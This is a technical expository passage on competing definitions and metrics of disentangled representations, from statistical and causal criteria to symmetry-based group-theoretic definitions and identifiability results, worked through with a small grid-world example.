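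*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that accurate codes for two correlated factors must themselves be correlated, so even training with labels cannot make them independent. It proposes a weaker requirement, conditional independence. Once the value of a factor is known, the part of the code that stores it should give no further information about the other parts.

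For a reinforcement learning agent, the correlations also depend on its policy. If the agent mostly repaints the object while the object is on the left, column and colour are correlated in its data, but they may not be under another policy. A change of policy can therefore stop the same code from being factorial, even though the world works as before. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, describe this as a common loophole in statistical definitions, which treat the distribution of the factors as fixed. The approach remains in use despite these objections. For example, *L-VAE* (2025), which makes β learnable, assumes that the observations come from independent, normally distributed sources.

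### Separate control

An agent can do more than watch for correlations. Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Factors*, proposed that a feature deserves its own place in the code if some policy changes it and leaves the other features alone. They measure this with a quantity called selectivity. If h_k(o) is entry k of the code for observation o, and the agent action a leads to observation o′, then

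sel(o, a, k) = E[ |h_k(o′) − h_k(o)| / Σ_j |h_j(o′) − h_j(o)| ].

Selectivity is the change in entry k divided by the total change in all entries. If only entry k changes, its selectivity is 1. If only two entries change, by equal amounts, each has a selectivity of 0.5.

The agent learns one policy π_k for each entry, together with an encoder and a decoder. Training minimises, on average over observations,

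½‖o − ô‖² − λ Σ_k Σ_a π_k(a | o) · sel(o, a, k),

where ô is the reconstruction and λ sets the weight of selectivity. The first term keeps information in the code, and the second favours an arrangement in which each policy moves its own entry. The agent needs no reward from the environment.

Thomas and colleagues tested this in a small world where the agent pushes a square up, down, left or right. They used a version of selectivity that counts only increases in an entry, so "left" and "right" need separate entries. The encoder learned two entries for the horizontal position and two for the vertical. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the pictures well too, but its entries did not match the horizontal and vertical directions. The method still worked when up to half of the agent's actions failed or were replaced by random ones.

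Under this definition, the factors depend on what the agent can do. An agent that could move only diagonally would have no action that changes the column without changing the row, so the two diagonals would be better coordinates for it. Thomas and colleagues tested an agent with the four usual moves and an extra one that went down and left at once. The learned representation had no separate feature for the extra move, since the features for "down" and "left" already accounted for it.

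The main weakness is in handling anything the agent cannot influence, which Thomas and colleagues acknowledge for other agents and for changes that happen by themselves. The simulated car has no policy that changes a traffic light. The reconstruction term may keep the light in the code, but selectivity does not reward storing it separately from, say, the weather. The formula can even penalize keeping it. Suppose that each move changes the position entry by 1 and that a light entry flips between 0 and 1 on half of all steps, regardless of what the agent does. The position entry then has a selectivity of 1 when the light stays the same and 0.5 when it flips, or 0.75 on average. The encoder could raise this average by shrinking the light entry, even though the two features are already stored separately.

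Another problem arises when the number and type of objects vary. An entry can stand for the position of the red circle if there is always exactly one red circle. Otherwise, the agent also needs a way to mark which object an entry refers to, and Thomas and colleagues do not solve this.

### Separate intervention

A causal definition also asks what can change separately, but it does not require the agent to make the change. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, apply the word "disentangled" first to the process that generates the observations. Its factors G₁, …, G_K may have common causes C but must not affect one another:

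C = N_C,  G_i = f_i(C, N_i),  O = g(G₁, …, G_K, N_O).

The N terms are independent random influences, and each factor may depend on only some of the common causes. Suter and colleagues give the example of objects from 3D printers that can produce certain shapes only in certain colours. Shape and colour are correlated because the printer affects both, but repainting an object does not change its shape. P(shape | colour = red) may therefore differ from P(shape), whereas P(shape | do(colour = red)) equals it. The "do" means that the colour is set to red, not just observed to be red.

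This difference lets the definition handle correlated factors. For example, height and foot length can count as separate factors even though they nearly always vary together in the data.

To test an encoder, Suter and colleagues take a part Z_L of the code that should store the factors G_I, and measure how far it moves when other factors G_J change:

d( E[Z_L | do(G_I = g_I)], E[Z_L | do(G_I = g_I, G_J = g_J)] ),

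where d is a distance. For example, a robot that grasps objects needs a part of its code for shape. A researcher sets the shape to a cube, averages that part over the other factors, and then also sets the colour to red. If the average moves, a change of colour could mislead a grasping policy that relies on this part. The final score uses the largest shift for each setting, so failures on unusual combinations count too.

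Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, extend the idea to variables that do affect one another. They write the joint distribution as

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = Π P(z_i | direct causes of z_i).

Each conditional probability describes one causal mechanism, and the mechanisms must be independent although the variables need not be. In *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), independence means that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged and knowing one gives no information about the others. Suppose a pedestrian button turns a traffic light red, and the red light makes drivers brake. The three variables are strongly dependent, but an engineer can rewire the button without changing how drivers respond to a red light. If none of the variables causes another, the formula reduces to the one for factorial codes.

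Under Schölkopf and colleagues' causal definition, a disentangled representation can have separate entries for the button and the light, with a mechanism linking them. Under Suter and colleagues' causal definition, the process is not disentangled, because pressing the button changes the light.

Suter and colleagues relate their definition to work on separately controllable factors but point out that theirs is broader. Under their definition, a traffic light is a factor even for a car that cannot switch it, because someone else could.

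Choosing the variables is the hard part. A robot's position on an open floor can be described by its distances east and north of a starting point, or by its distances north-east and north-west. In both descriptions, an experimenter can change one coordinate while holding the other fixed, so causal separateness does not favour either. In practice, the researcher supplies the list of factors, and the test shows only whether the representation matches that list. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi et al., 2020) leaves the selection to the application, and mentions pictures of fruit, where type and colour are different concepts but a banana is seldom red. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) adds that strict definitions often apply only to toy datasets whose factors are fixed in advance.

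### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

When researchers know the factors, they can check a code directly. Eastwood and Williams (2018) and Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), the latter in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, independently arrived at nearly the same three properties. The names here are Ridgeway and Mozer's, with Eastwood and Williams's in brackets.

- Modularity (disentanglement): each entry of the code carries information about at most one factor.
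- Compactness (completeness): each factor takes up only one entry, or a few.
- Explicitness (informativeness): a predictor can recover each factor from the code, preferably a simple one.

Ridgeway and Mozer compute modularity from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let m_if be the mutual information between entry i and factor f, θ_i the largest of these values for entry i, and N the number of factors. The entry's score is

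1 − Σ m_if² / (θ_i² (N − 1)),

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. An entry that is informative about only one factor scores 1, and an entry equally informative about all of them scores 0.

Eastwood and Williams instead train a predictor for each factor and record how heavily it relies on each entry of the representation. They convert an entry's weights into shares P_1, …, P_K over the K factors and score the entry as 1 − H(P), where H is the entropy of the shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if the entry matters for only one factor. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to the entries' shares in predicting one factor.

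Modularity alone does not make a representation useful. Zhang and Sugiyama note that an encoder that gives every observation the same code is perfectly modular, because no entry depends on more than one factor. Such an encoder is not explicit, since the factors cannot be recovered from its code.

Researchers disagree about compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their definition because of factors such as an object's orientation. A single number for the angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 although the object has barely turned, whereas the pair (sin θ, cos θ) changes smoothly. They also argue that allowing redundancy gives a network more good solutions to find. Eastwood and Williams keep compactness in their framework, but they concede that one coordinate with a normal prior cannot capture a circular factor accurately. Their own networks spread the teapot's viewing direction over several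 coordinates, some of which resembled sines and cosines.

### One position in three codes

The object's position in the four-by-four grid shows how these choices affect the scores. Leave colour aside, and let x be the column and y the row, each from 0 to 3 and all 16 positions equally probable. Here are three codes that lose no information:

- the plain code (x, y);
- the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2);
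- two points on circles, (cos 90x°, sin 90x°, cos 90y°, sin 90y°), so that columns 0, 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

The plain code is modular and compact. The rotated code is neither, since both entries depend on both factors and recovering the column takes both entries. The circular code is modular but not compact, because it uses two entries per factor. However, it preserves the wrap-around, because a step from column 3 to column 0 moves the code exactly as far as any other step, while the plain code jumps from one end of its range to the other.

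The table shows the results of applying several of the formulas to these codes. One is the mutual information gap, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018. For each factor, this metric takes the information that the most informative entry gives about the factor, subtracts the information that the second most informative entry gives, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy.

| Test | Plain | Rotated | Circular |
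|---|---|---|---|
| Entries statistically independent | yes | no | no |
| Highest selectivity for a step from column 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift in the column's part when the row changes | 0 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Modularity by mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness with linear predictors | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information gap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical error of a linear prediction, in columns | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
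| Explicitness with linear classifiers | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |

The table's third row gives Suter and colleagues' distance for column 1, comparing the code when the row variable is left free with the code when it is set to 3. The rotated code has no separate part for the column, so its distance is calculated from its first entry.

The circular code gets a perfect score on modularity but 0 on the mutual information gap. Its sine and cosine are equally informative about the column, so there is no gap between the most informative entry and the second most informative. The rotated code, whose entries mix the two factors, also scores 0 on this metric. Selectivity fails to distinguish the codes for a similar reason, because a step right changes both the sine and the cosine. Thomas and colleagues also describe a version of selectivity that uses learned directions of change instead of single entries,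 so a factor doesn't have to correspond to one number.

Explicitness depends on the predictor used to measure it. A linear formula recovers the column number exactly from the plain or the rotated code, but is off by half a column on the circular code. Ridgeway and Mozer instead use linear classifiers, one for each value of a factor, and with these the circular code scores higher than the other two. To pick out column 1 in the plain code, a linear classifier would have to score it above both column 0 and column 2, which is impossible because a linear score can only rise or fall as the column number increases. In the circular code, the columns are the corners of a square, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other three.

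The definitions also differ on the rotated code. The metrics in the table treat the individual entries as the parts of the code, so a rotated code scores poorly. The symmetry-based definition allows the parts to be directions, so the rotated code still counts as disentangled.

*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) shows the same disagreement on a larger set of codes, built with known faults. A rotated code received 0.96 from the metric in the β-VAE paper, 0.40 from Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score and 0.17 from the mutual information gap. The β-VAE metric holds one factor fixed in pairs of observations and trains a linear classifier to identify that factor from the average differences between the codes. The classifier can succeed even when every entry mixes several factors, as long as fixing different factors produces different patterns. It did no better than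 chance on the 45-degree grid code because fixing the column and fixing the row produce the same pattern.

Metrics also disagree about partially mixed codes. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) describes a test in which codes were gradually mixed. The mutual information gap fell to 0 before the mixing was complete, while the β-VAE metric did not change. Carbonneau and colleagues note that most metrics agree on simple datasets but not on complex, realistic ones. A report that one method "disentangles better" than another therefore means little without the name of the metric, and separate scores for modularity and explicitness are more useful than a single score.

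### Attempts to unify the definitions

In their meta-analysis, Zhang and Sugiyama use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, to find what the definitions have in common. For two factors, their result is easy to state without it. Let f be the map from factors to codes. It is modular if

f(x, y) = (f₁(x), f₂(y)),

and explicit if some decoder d undoes it, so that d(f(x, y)) = (x, y). They argue that these two properties should define disentanglement. They also proved that a code with both properties lets one recover each factor from its own part alone, so an agent that needs only the column can safely drop everything else.

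The reverse does not hold, because if each part of a code contains a full copy of both factors, the column can be recovered from the first part and the row from the second, but the code is not modular. The circular code passes if each sine and cosine pair counts as one part. Zhang and Sugiyama thus agree with Ridgeway and Mozer on compactness. They also show that the symmetry-based definition is a special case of the same structure, though it must also require explicitness to exclude a constant code.

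Metrics derived from the same definition can still disagree. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama derived five modularity metrics from the formula above. All five give a perfect score to exactly the same codes, but their scores for the rotated code ranged from 0.05 to 0.80. One metric uses the largest deviation from modularity and another averages squared deviations, so the choice of metric matters whenever a code is imperfect.

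More recent work has relaxed the match between factors and parts. In *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), each factor belongs to exactly one part of the code, but a part may hold several factors. A grid code with one part for position and another for colour is then partially disentangled, even if the position part mixes column and row. This suits cases where the right coordinates are unclear, such as the robot on the open floor.

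These definitions specify how a code should relate to a given list of factors, but not which factors belong on the list. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that a network can discover factors without labels only if there is a definition of a factor that does not depend on human judgement. It rejects statistical independence as that definition because the results often clash with human intuition, and looks instead for a property of the function that turns factors into observations. It aims to bring disentanglement and causality into one framework.

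The formula in *Mechanistic Independence* contains no probabilities, so a code can satisfy it even when factors are correlated, as height and foot length are in people. But the formula applies only to combinations of factors that can occur. If the object in the grid always has colour 0 in column 0, colour 1 in column 1 and so on, an entry that records the colour is identical to one that records the column, and no definition of this form can distinguish them. An agent that can repaint the object without moving it can produce the missing combinations, and the two entries then differ.

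## The definition based on transformations of the world

In their 2018 paper, Higgins and colleagues start from the changes that the world can undergo, whereas most definitions of disentanglement take a list of factors as given. For example, moving an apple from a table to a bag changes its position but not its colour. They argue that data have usable structure because many transformations change some properties and leave the rest alone. Under their definition, a factor of variation is whatever one independent set of transformations changes.

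The four-by-four grid with four colours has 64 world states, and "one step right" has a different result in each. But the step changes only the column, and it does so in the same way for every row and colour. An agent that stores the column separately therefore has four cases to learn instead of 64.

### The analogy with physics

Higgins and colleagues take the idea from physics, where a symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged. Noether's theorem links conservation laws to continuous symmetries. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times, and momentum because they are the same in all places. Physicists have also used symmetry to make predictions, as when Gell-Mann predicted the omega-minus particle in 1962 from a symmetry-based classification, two years before experimenters observed it. Physicists came to study transformations as well as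 objects, and Higgins and colleagues suggest that a similar change of focus could help artificial intelligence.

The analogy is loose, because "symmetry" has a stricter meaning in physics. As Higgins and colleagues note in the 2022 review, a physical symmetry preserves the action, a quantity from which the equations of motion follow. (This "action" is unrelated to an agent's actions or to group actions.) In the grid, a change of colour counts as a symmetry because the object remains the same object. The colour changes in discrete steps, so Noether's theorem does not apply and no conservation law follows. The change need not preserve the reward either. The reflection of the corridor with the flickering light was a symmetry in a stricter sense, because it preserved rewards and transitions once "left" and "right" were swapped. The success of symmetry in physics makes the proposal plausible,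 but it is not evidence that agents learn better with such a code.

The 2022 review gives two reasons that concern agents more directly. First, physics constrains which tasks are worth solving. An agent benefits from knowing how to handle rocks or water, and much less from knowing how to handle an arbitrary region of space. Second, symmetry reduces the amount to be learned. If a problem stays the same under reflection, a model with the reflection built in needs to learn only half the cases. This works only if the right answer respects the symmetry, which depends on the task.

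### Three conditions

Let G be a group of transformations that acts on the set of world states W, and suppose that G is a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ. Let f again be the map from world states to representations. Higgins and colleagues call the representation disentangled with respect to this product if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a group action of G on the set of representations Z.
2. The map f is equivariant: f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g and every world state w.
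3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, and only the members of Gᵢ change Zᵢ.

The last condition means that a combined transformation works on each part separately:

(g₁, …, gₙ)·(z₁, …, zₙ) = (g₁·z₁, …, gₙ·zₙ).

These conditions do not involve probabilities, so changing the agent's policy does not affect whether a code is disentangled in this sense, although it can make the parts of the code statistically dependent.

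The conditions depend on what the agent can see. When a pillar hides one square of the grid, the four world states with the object behind it share one code, because they differ only in the object's colour. One step right brings the object into view, and the four states then produce four different pictures. No rule can turn one code into four different ones, so f can be equivariant only if it ignores colour everywhere. Higgins and colleagues reply that an agent can often recover the missing information by moving its sensors.

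In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) state the definition without world states by letting the group act directly on observations. This is more practical because nobody observes W itself. They show that the two versions are equivalent if different world states always produce different observations and exactly one transformation leads from any state to any other.

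The linear version adds that Z is a vector space and that each transformation g acts on it as multiplication by a matrix ρ(g). Doing one transformation after another then corresponds to multiplying their matrices, ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), and "do nothing" corresponds to the identity matrix. In coordinates that follow the parts, each matrix is block-diagonal, with one block per factor and zeros elsewhere. (Mathematicians call ρ a "representation" of the group, which is a different thing from the agent's representation.)

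### The grid in complex numbers

For a grid with N columns, N rows and N colours, Higgins and colleagues give a code that meets the linear version:

f(x, y, c) = (exp(2πi x/N), exp(2πi y/N), exp(2πi c/N)).

Each entry is a complex number on the circle of radius 1, and x/N is the fraction of a full turn. With N = 4, columns 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, i, −1 and −i. The world state (3, 1, 2) has the code (−i, i, −1).

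"Move right" multiplies the first entry by exp(2πi/4) = i and leaves the other two unchanged. Since −i · i = 1, the new code is (1, i, −1), which is the code of (0, 1, 2). The object wraps around to column 0 without any special rule for the edge. Because i⁴ = 1, four steps return it to its starting column.

The same code works in real numbers if each complex number a + bi becomes the pair (a, b). Multiplication by exp(2πi/N) is then a rotation, with the matrix

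R = [cos(2π/N), −sin(2π/N); sin(2π/N), cos(2π/N)],

where the semicolon separates the rows. For N = 4 this is [0, −1; 1, 0], which takes (0, −1), the code of column 3, to (1, 0), the code of column 0. The whole code has six real numbers, and "move right" is a six-by-six matrix with R as its first block and two identity blocks for row and colour. For the object's position alone, this is the circular code that scored 1 for modularity and 0 on the mutual information gap.

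Higgins and colleagues expect linearity to make a transition model much easier to learn. Suppose an agent has this code and has seen the object move only from column 0 to 1 and from column 1 to 2. In the code, these moves take (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). These two examples determine all four entries of R, so the agent can predict the step from column 3 to column 0 without having seen it. With the plain code (column, row, colour), the same examples suggest the rule "add 1", which fails at the edge.

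The plain code meets the three conditions but not the linear version. A linear rule on a single real number can only multiply it by a constant a, and no multiplication turns 0 into 1. Renumbering the columns doesn't help, because four steps right must leave the code unchanged, so a⁴ = 1 and a is either 1 or −1. If a = 1, the code never changes. If a = −1, it alternates between two values, so it records only whether the column is odd or even.

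Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, state a theorem that in a wrap-around world where an agent has a position but no colour, the only linear disentangled code with two real dimensions is a constant one. The proof overlooks the case a = −1, in which a step flips the sign of a coordinate. The theorem is therefore false as stated when the number of columns is even, because the odd-or-even code is a counterexample. Two dimensions are still too few in practice, because with more than two columns and more than two rows, a linear disentangled code that distinguishes all positions needs two real numbers for each direction, four in total.

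### Dimensions, axes and rotations in 3D

The definition addresses several old disputes. It allows a part to have several dimensions, so it does not require compactness. A colour part, for example, may use one number for hue or three for red, green and blue. In the linear version, the group determines how many dimensions a part needs. The definition also favours no particular axes, so the rotated position code still counts as disentangled.

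Researchers also disagreed about whether a linear decoder should be able to recover each factor. The basic definition does not require this. Higgins and colleagues write in the 2022 review that the linear version of the definition makes task-relevant information available to linear decoders. With the grid's circular code, a linear classifier can identify the column, but a linear formula cannot compute the column number.

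The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural, such as splitting the representation of a solid object's orientation into three parts, one for rotation about each of the x, y and z axes. This split fails because rotations about different axes do not commute. If an arrow points up, along the z axis, a quarter-turn about the x axis lays it along the y axis, and a quarter-turn about the z axis then swings it round to the x axis. In the opposite order, the turn about z leaves the arrow pointing up, and the turn about x then lays it along the y axis.

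A code with a separate part for each axis cannot reflect this difference. Changing the x part and then the z part gives the same result as changing them in the reverse order, so the two final orientations would have the same code. Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Homomorphism Autoencoder* that the group of 3D rotations is simple, so it has no non-trivial direct product decomposition. Simplicity also implies that if any rotation other than "do nothing" leaves an equivariant code unchanged, every rotation does. The rotation that leads from one of the two final orientations to the other leaves a three-part code unchanged, so every other rotation does too, and the code cannot store any information about orientation.

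All 3D rotations therefore belong in one part of the representation, which can still be separate from colour. In *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020) trained a network on pictures of a teapot that could turn by 72 degrees about each axis, against a background that cycled through five colours. The network learned to represent the rotations in three dimensions and the colours in two others.

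Three dimensions are enough to tell the rotations apart, but not the orientations. A three-number code that rotates with the teapot can store only the direction of one arrow fixed to it, such as one along the spout. If the teapot rolls about that arrow, its orientation changes but the arrow and the code do not. Keurti and colleagues make this point about a single three-dimensional block, whose codes would lie on a sphere. Their network, trained on pictures of a rotating model rabbit, used one three-dimensional block and one five-dimensional block.

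### Codes that pass but lose information

The spout code meets the linear version of the definition for rotations, although it cannot tell all orientations apart. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that one can lose far more. Give every world state the same code z₀, and let every transformation act on Z by doing nothing. Then

f(g·w) = z₀ = g·f(w),

so f is equivariant. No part ever changes, so none changes under the wrong factor, and "do nothing" is a matrix multiplication. The constant code is therefore a linear disentangled representation with respect to every decomposition of every group.

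Higgins and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an equivariant representation as a whole still preserves all information, but the constant code is a counterexample. In 2022 they wrote only that an equivariant representation is likely to preserve more information than an invariant one.

One possible fix is to require each factor of the group to change something in its own part, as Quessard and colleagues do when they restate the definition. This rules out the do-nothing rule but still allows a code that retains no information about the picture. Suppose Z has six dimensions, the transformations act by the rotation matrices from the grid, and the encoder outputs six zeros for every picture. The matrices change most points of Z but leave zero fixed, so all the conditions hold.

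The extra condition must therefore apply to f, not just to the action on Z. The simplest such condition is that different world states have different codes. This excludes the constant code, the odd-or-even code and the spout code, and it agrees with Zhang and Sugiyama's view that disentanglement needs explicitness as well as modularity. Training with a reconstruction error can enforce the condition for observations. Keurti and colleagues show that a constant encoder predicts its own next code perfectly, whereas perfect reconstruction requires different codes for different observations.

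For an agent with a narrow task, one could require different codes only for world states that differ in a feature the task depends on. The symmetry-based definition does not determine which features those are, so it cannot replace a theory of what information a representation should keep.

### The choice of decomposition

A representation is disentangled only with respect to a chosen decomposition of the group, and the same group may have several. The grid's group splits into column × row × colour or, more coarsely, into position × colour. A code that mixes column and row but keeps colour separate is disentangled only under the second decomposition. Higgins and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because different tasks may need different levels of detail.

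Some decompositions are much less sensible. Leave the row aside, so that 16 transformations of column and colour remain. They split into a cycle of column changes and a cycle of colour changes, each with four members. But they also split into these two cycles:

- "one step right and one colour back", repeated up to three times;
- "one colour on", repeated up to three times.

The two cycles share only "do nothing", their members commute, and together they produce all 16 transformations. The code (column, colour + column), where the sum wraps around after 3, is disentangled with respect to this decomposition, because the combined move changes only the first entry and a change of colour changes only the second. Yet an ordinary step right changes both entries. Requiring the entries to be statistically independent would not rule out this code either.

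There are 12 ways to split the 16 transformations into two cycles of four, and only one of them separates column from colour. The abstract group alone does not identify which one. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they assume that the structure of the world determines a "natural" decomposition, take it as given, and leave finding it to later work. So the researcher still supplies the list of factors. The improvement is that the list must now correspond to a direct product, a requirement that the three axes of rotation do not meet.

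The 2018 paper also discusses finer decompositions, but makes a mistake. It states that a cyclic group of N members can split into smaller groups whenever N is not prime, and gives N = 4 as an example, with each of the grid's three cycles splitting into two. A cycle of four cannot split this way. Its factors would have two members each, so doing any transformation twice would change nothing, but moving one step right twice changes the position by two steps.

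A cycle of six splits into a group of two and a group of three. Suppose a grid has six columns, and the code for each column is the remainders when its number is divided by 2 and by 3. Column 5 has the code (1, 2). Moving three steps right from there leads to column 2, with the code (0, 2), so only the first entry changes. Moving two steps right from column 5 leads to column 1, with the code (1, 1), so only the second entry changes. In general, a cycle of N columns splits if N is the product of two numbers greater than 1 that have no common factor. Cycles of 6, 10 and 12 split, but cycles of 4, 8 and 9 do not.

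As a result, horizontal position is always a single factor in a grid with four columns but can count as two in a grid with six. Few people would call this a natural difference between the two worlds. Higgins and colleagues do not consider extra splits a serious problem, since only the relevant parts need to be used for a later task. In the six-column grid, however, a task that depends on position needs both remainders, and each step of one column changes both. The split makes the code harder to use without separating anything that would be useful for the agent to treat separately.

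### Pictures that look the same after a transformation

Another objection is that disentanglement can require a discontinuous encoder, whereas neural networks usually compute continuous functions. In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) consider a network that must handle many shapes and store an object's angle separately from its shape. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. If one corner has a tiny bump, the turn changes the picture very slightly, but the stored angle must still change by 120 degrees. The encoder therefore has to produce very different outputs for nearly identical pictures. Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous encoder defined on all possible images can separate a finite group of transformations from the rest of the image in this way.

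The theorem assumes that the part of the representation for the transformation stores nothing else. The definition of Higgins and colleagues is less strict and allows the angle's part to depend on shape as well. In a linear code, the two numbers for the angle can then shrink towards zero as the picture becomes more symmetric. For the bumped triangle, they are close to zero, and a turn of 120 degrees changes them only a little. The grid with its single square object avoids this problem because every transformation except "do nothing" changes the picture.

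But symmetric pictures can make the definition impossible to satisfy, even if the representation doesn't have to be continuous. Suppose the object in the grid is a diagonal stripe that fills four squares, from the bottom left corner to the top right. Because the edges wrap around, moving the stripe one step right produces the same picture as moving it one step down. The column part of the code cannot change, because a vertical move must leave it alone, and the row part cannot change, because a horizontal move must leave it alone. But the picture does change, so any representation that separates horizontal from vertical movement must give two different pictures the same code, which loses information.

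Bouchacourt and colleagues propose a looser definition in which each transformation may change the whole code. The code must still be equivariant, and the group must still be built from smaller groups that share only the "do nothing" transformation, but transformations from different groups need not commute. Quarter-turns and flips of a square picture would then count as separate factors, which the definition of Higgins and colleagues does not allow. However, the looser definition no longer restricts how the code is arranged. The single number from 0 to 63 would satisfy it for the grid, although an agent cannot drop the colour from that number by deleting an entry.

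### Finding the decomposition by acting

Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover useful decompositions by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. For instance, gravity makes vertical movement behave differently from horizontal movement, so an agent that handles objects could learn to separate the two. The agent can choose its own experiments, whereas statistical methods usually look for independence in a fixed dataset.

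Quessard and colleagues turned a version of this idea into a training penalty. Their network represents each action as a combination of rotations in the code, and the penalty favours using a single rotation per action. If the actions in the grid are "right", "up" and "next colour", the penalty favours the natural decomposition. But suppose the agent has no plain "right" and can only step right while moving the colour one place back. The possible transformations of the world are the same, but the penalty now favours the code (column, colour + column), with each entry on its own circle. So the decomposition that counts as natural depends on the agent's set of actions, as it did for selectivity.

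Keurti and colleagues reduced this dependence. Their agent moved a heart-shaped object by small random amounts, often horizontally and vertically at once, without knowing in advance how the moves combined. Training that favoured block-diagonal matrices still produced separate parts for horizontal and vertical movement. Tonnaer and colleagues instead supply the group and its decomposition in advance. They call this a relatively strong assumption but note that experts often know about cyclic factors such as rotation, and that transformations between observations are easy to record in reinforcement learning.

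An agent's actions cannot always stand in for the world's symmetries, because some actions, such as eating an item, are irreversible and so do not belong to a group. When actions can be used this way, the agent needs a record of which action led from one observation to the next, which a collection of separate pictures does not provide.

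## Proofs about what can be learned from observation and from interaction

A definition of disentanglement describes a good representation, but an agent still has to learn one from data. The data might be separate pictures, or a record of which action led from each picture to the next. Theorists ask whether such data make the factors identifiable, meaning that every model that fits the data perfectly recovers the same factors, apart from harmless differences such as their order and scale. If two models fit the data perfectly but recover different factors, more data of the same kind cannot show which one is right.

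### Pictures alone

Suppose pictures of a disc vary in size and brightness. Call these factors z₁ and z₂, and let them be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now mix them:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new coordinates have the same distribution as the old ones. Each has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. A decoder that receives u can compute z from it and draw the same disc. The two models therefore produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, but changing only the disc's size changes both u₁ and u₂.

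*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this ambiguity extends beyond normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. One can build such a map by converting each factor to a normal variable with the same percentile, rotating, and converting back. For example, if both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1), rotates to (1.41, 0) and converts back to (0.92, 0.5). Researchers who study how to separate mixed signals had known similar results since 1999.

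The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating pictures. Methods that make assumptions may still work, but Locatello and colleagues point out that the assumptions must concern both the model and the data. For example, a network might learn z rather than u because z needs a simpler decoder, but that helps only if the true factors are the ones with the simpler decoder.

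### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the assumptions built into the methods of the time were enough in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models with the same network architecture, using six variants of the variational autoencoder (including β-VAE), six strengths of the penalty each variant adds, seven sets of images and 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights.

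On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Someone without labels for the true factors could not identify the runs that scored well by chance, because reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels had no consistent relation to the scores. Reusing settings from another dataset helped little. When Locatello and colleagues chose a setting by its score with one random seed and tested it with another seed, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same images and metric. This fell to 59.3% when the images changed, and to 54.9% when both the images and the metric changed.

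Many of the penalties were meant to make the entries of the code uncorrelated, and they did so for codes sampled from the encoder's output distribution. But researchers usually use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and for most methods the entries of the mean became more correlated as the penalty grew.

The study also examined whether disentangled codes reduce the data needed for later tasks. The task was to predict the true factors from the code, and data efficiency was measured as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is weak evidence against disentanglement, because the methods did not reliably produce disentangled codes and the task involved no decisions by an agent. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version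 of the study, states more cautiously that disentanglement does not necessarily reduce the data needed.

These results are about methods from 2018 that learned from unlabelled, unordered pictures. Locatello and colleagues suggested using data with some structure, such as sequences over time or interactions with an environment.

### Pictures without a record of actions

The symmetry-based definition also requires a group action on codes. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that unordered still pictures cannot determine it.

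The paper's example is an object that cycles through three colours. In one world, "next colour" turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. In another, it turns red into blue, blue into green and green into red. Both worlds have the same states, the same group of three transformations and the same pictures. A learner might place red, green and blue at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle and predict the next colour by turning 120 degrees. Its predictions would all be right in the first world and all wrong in the second.

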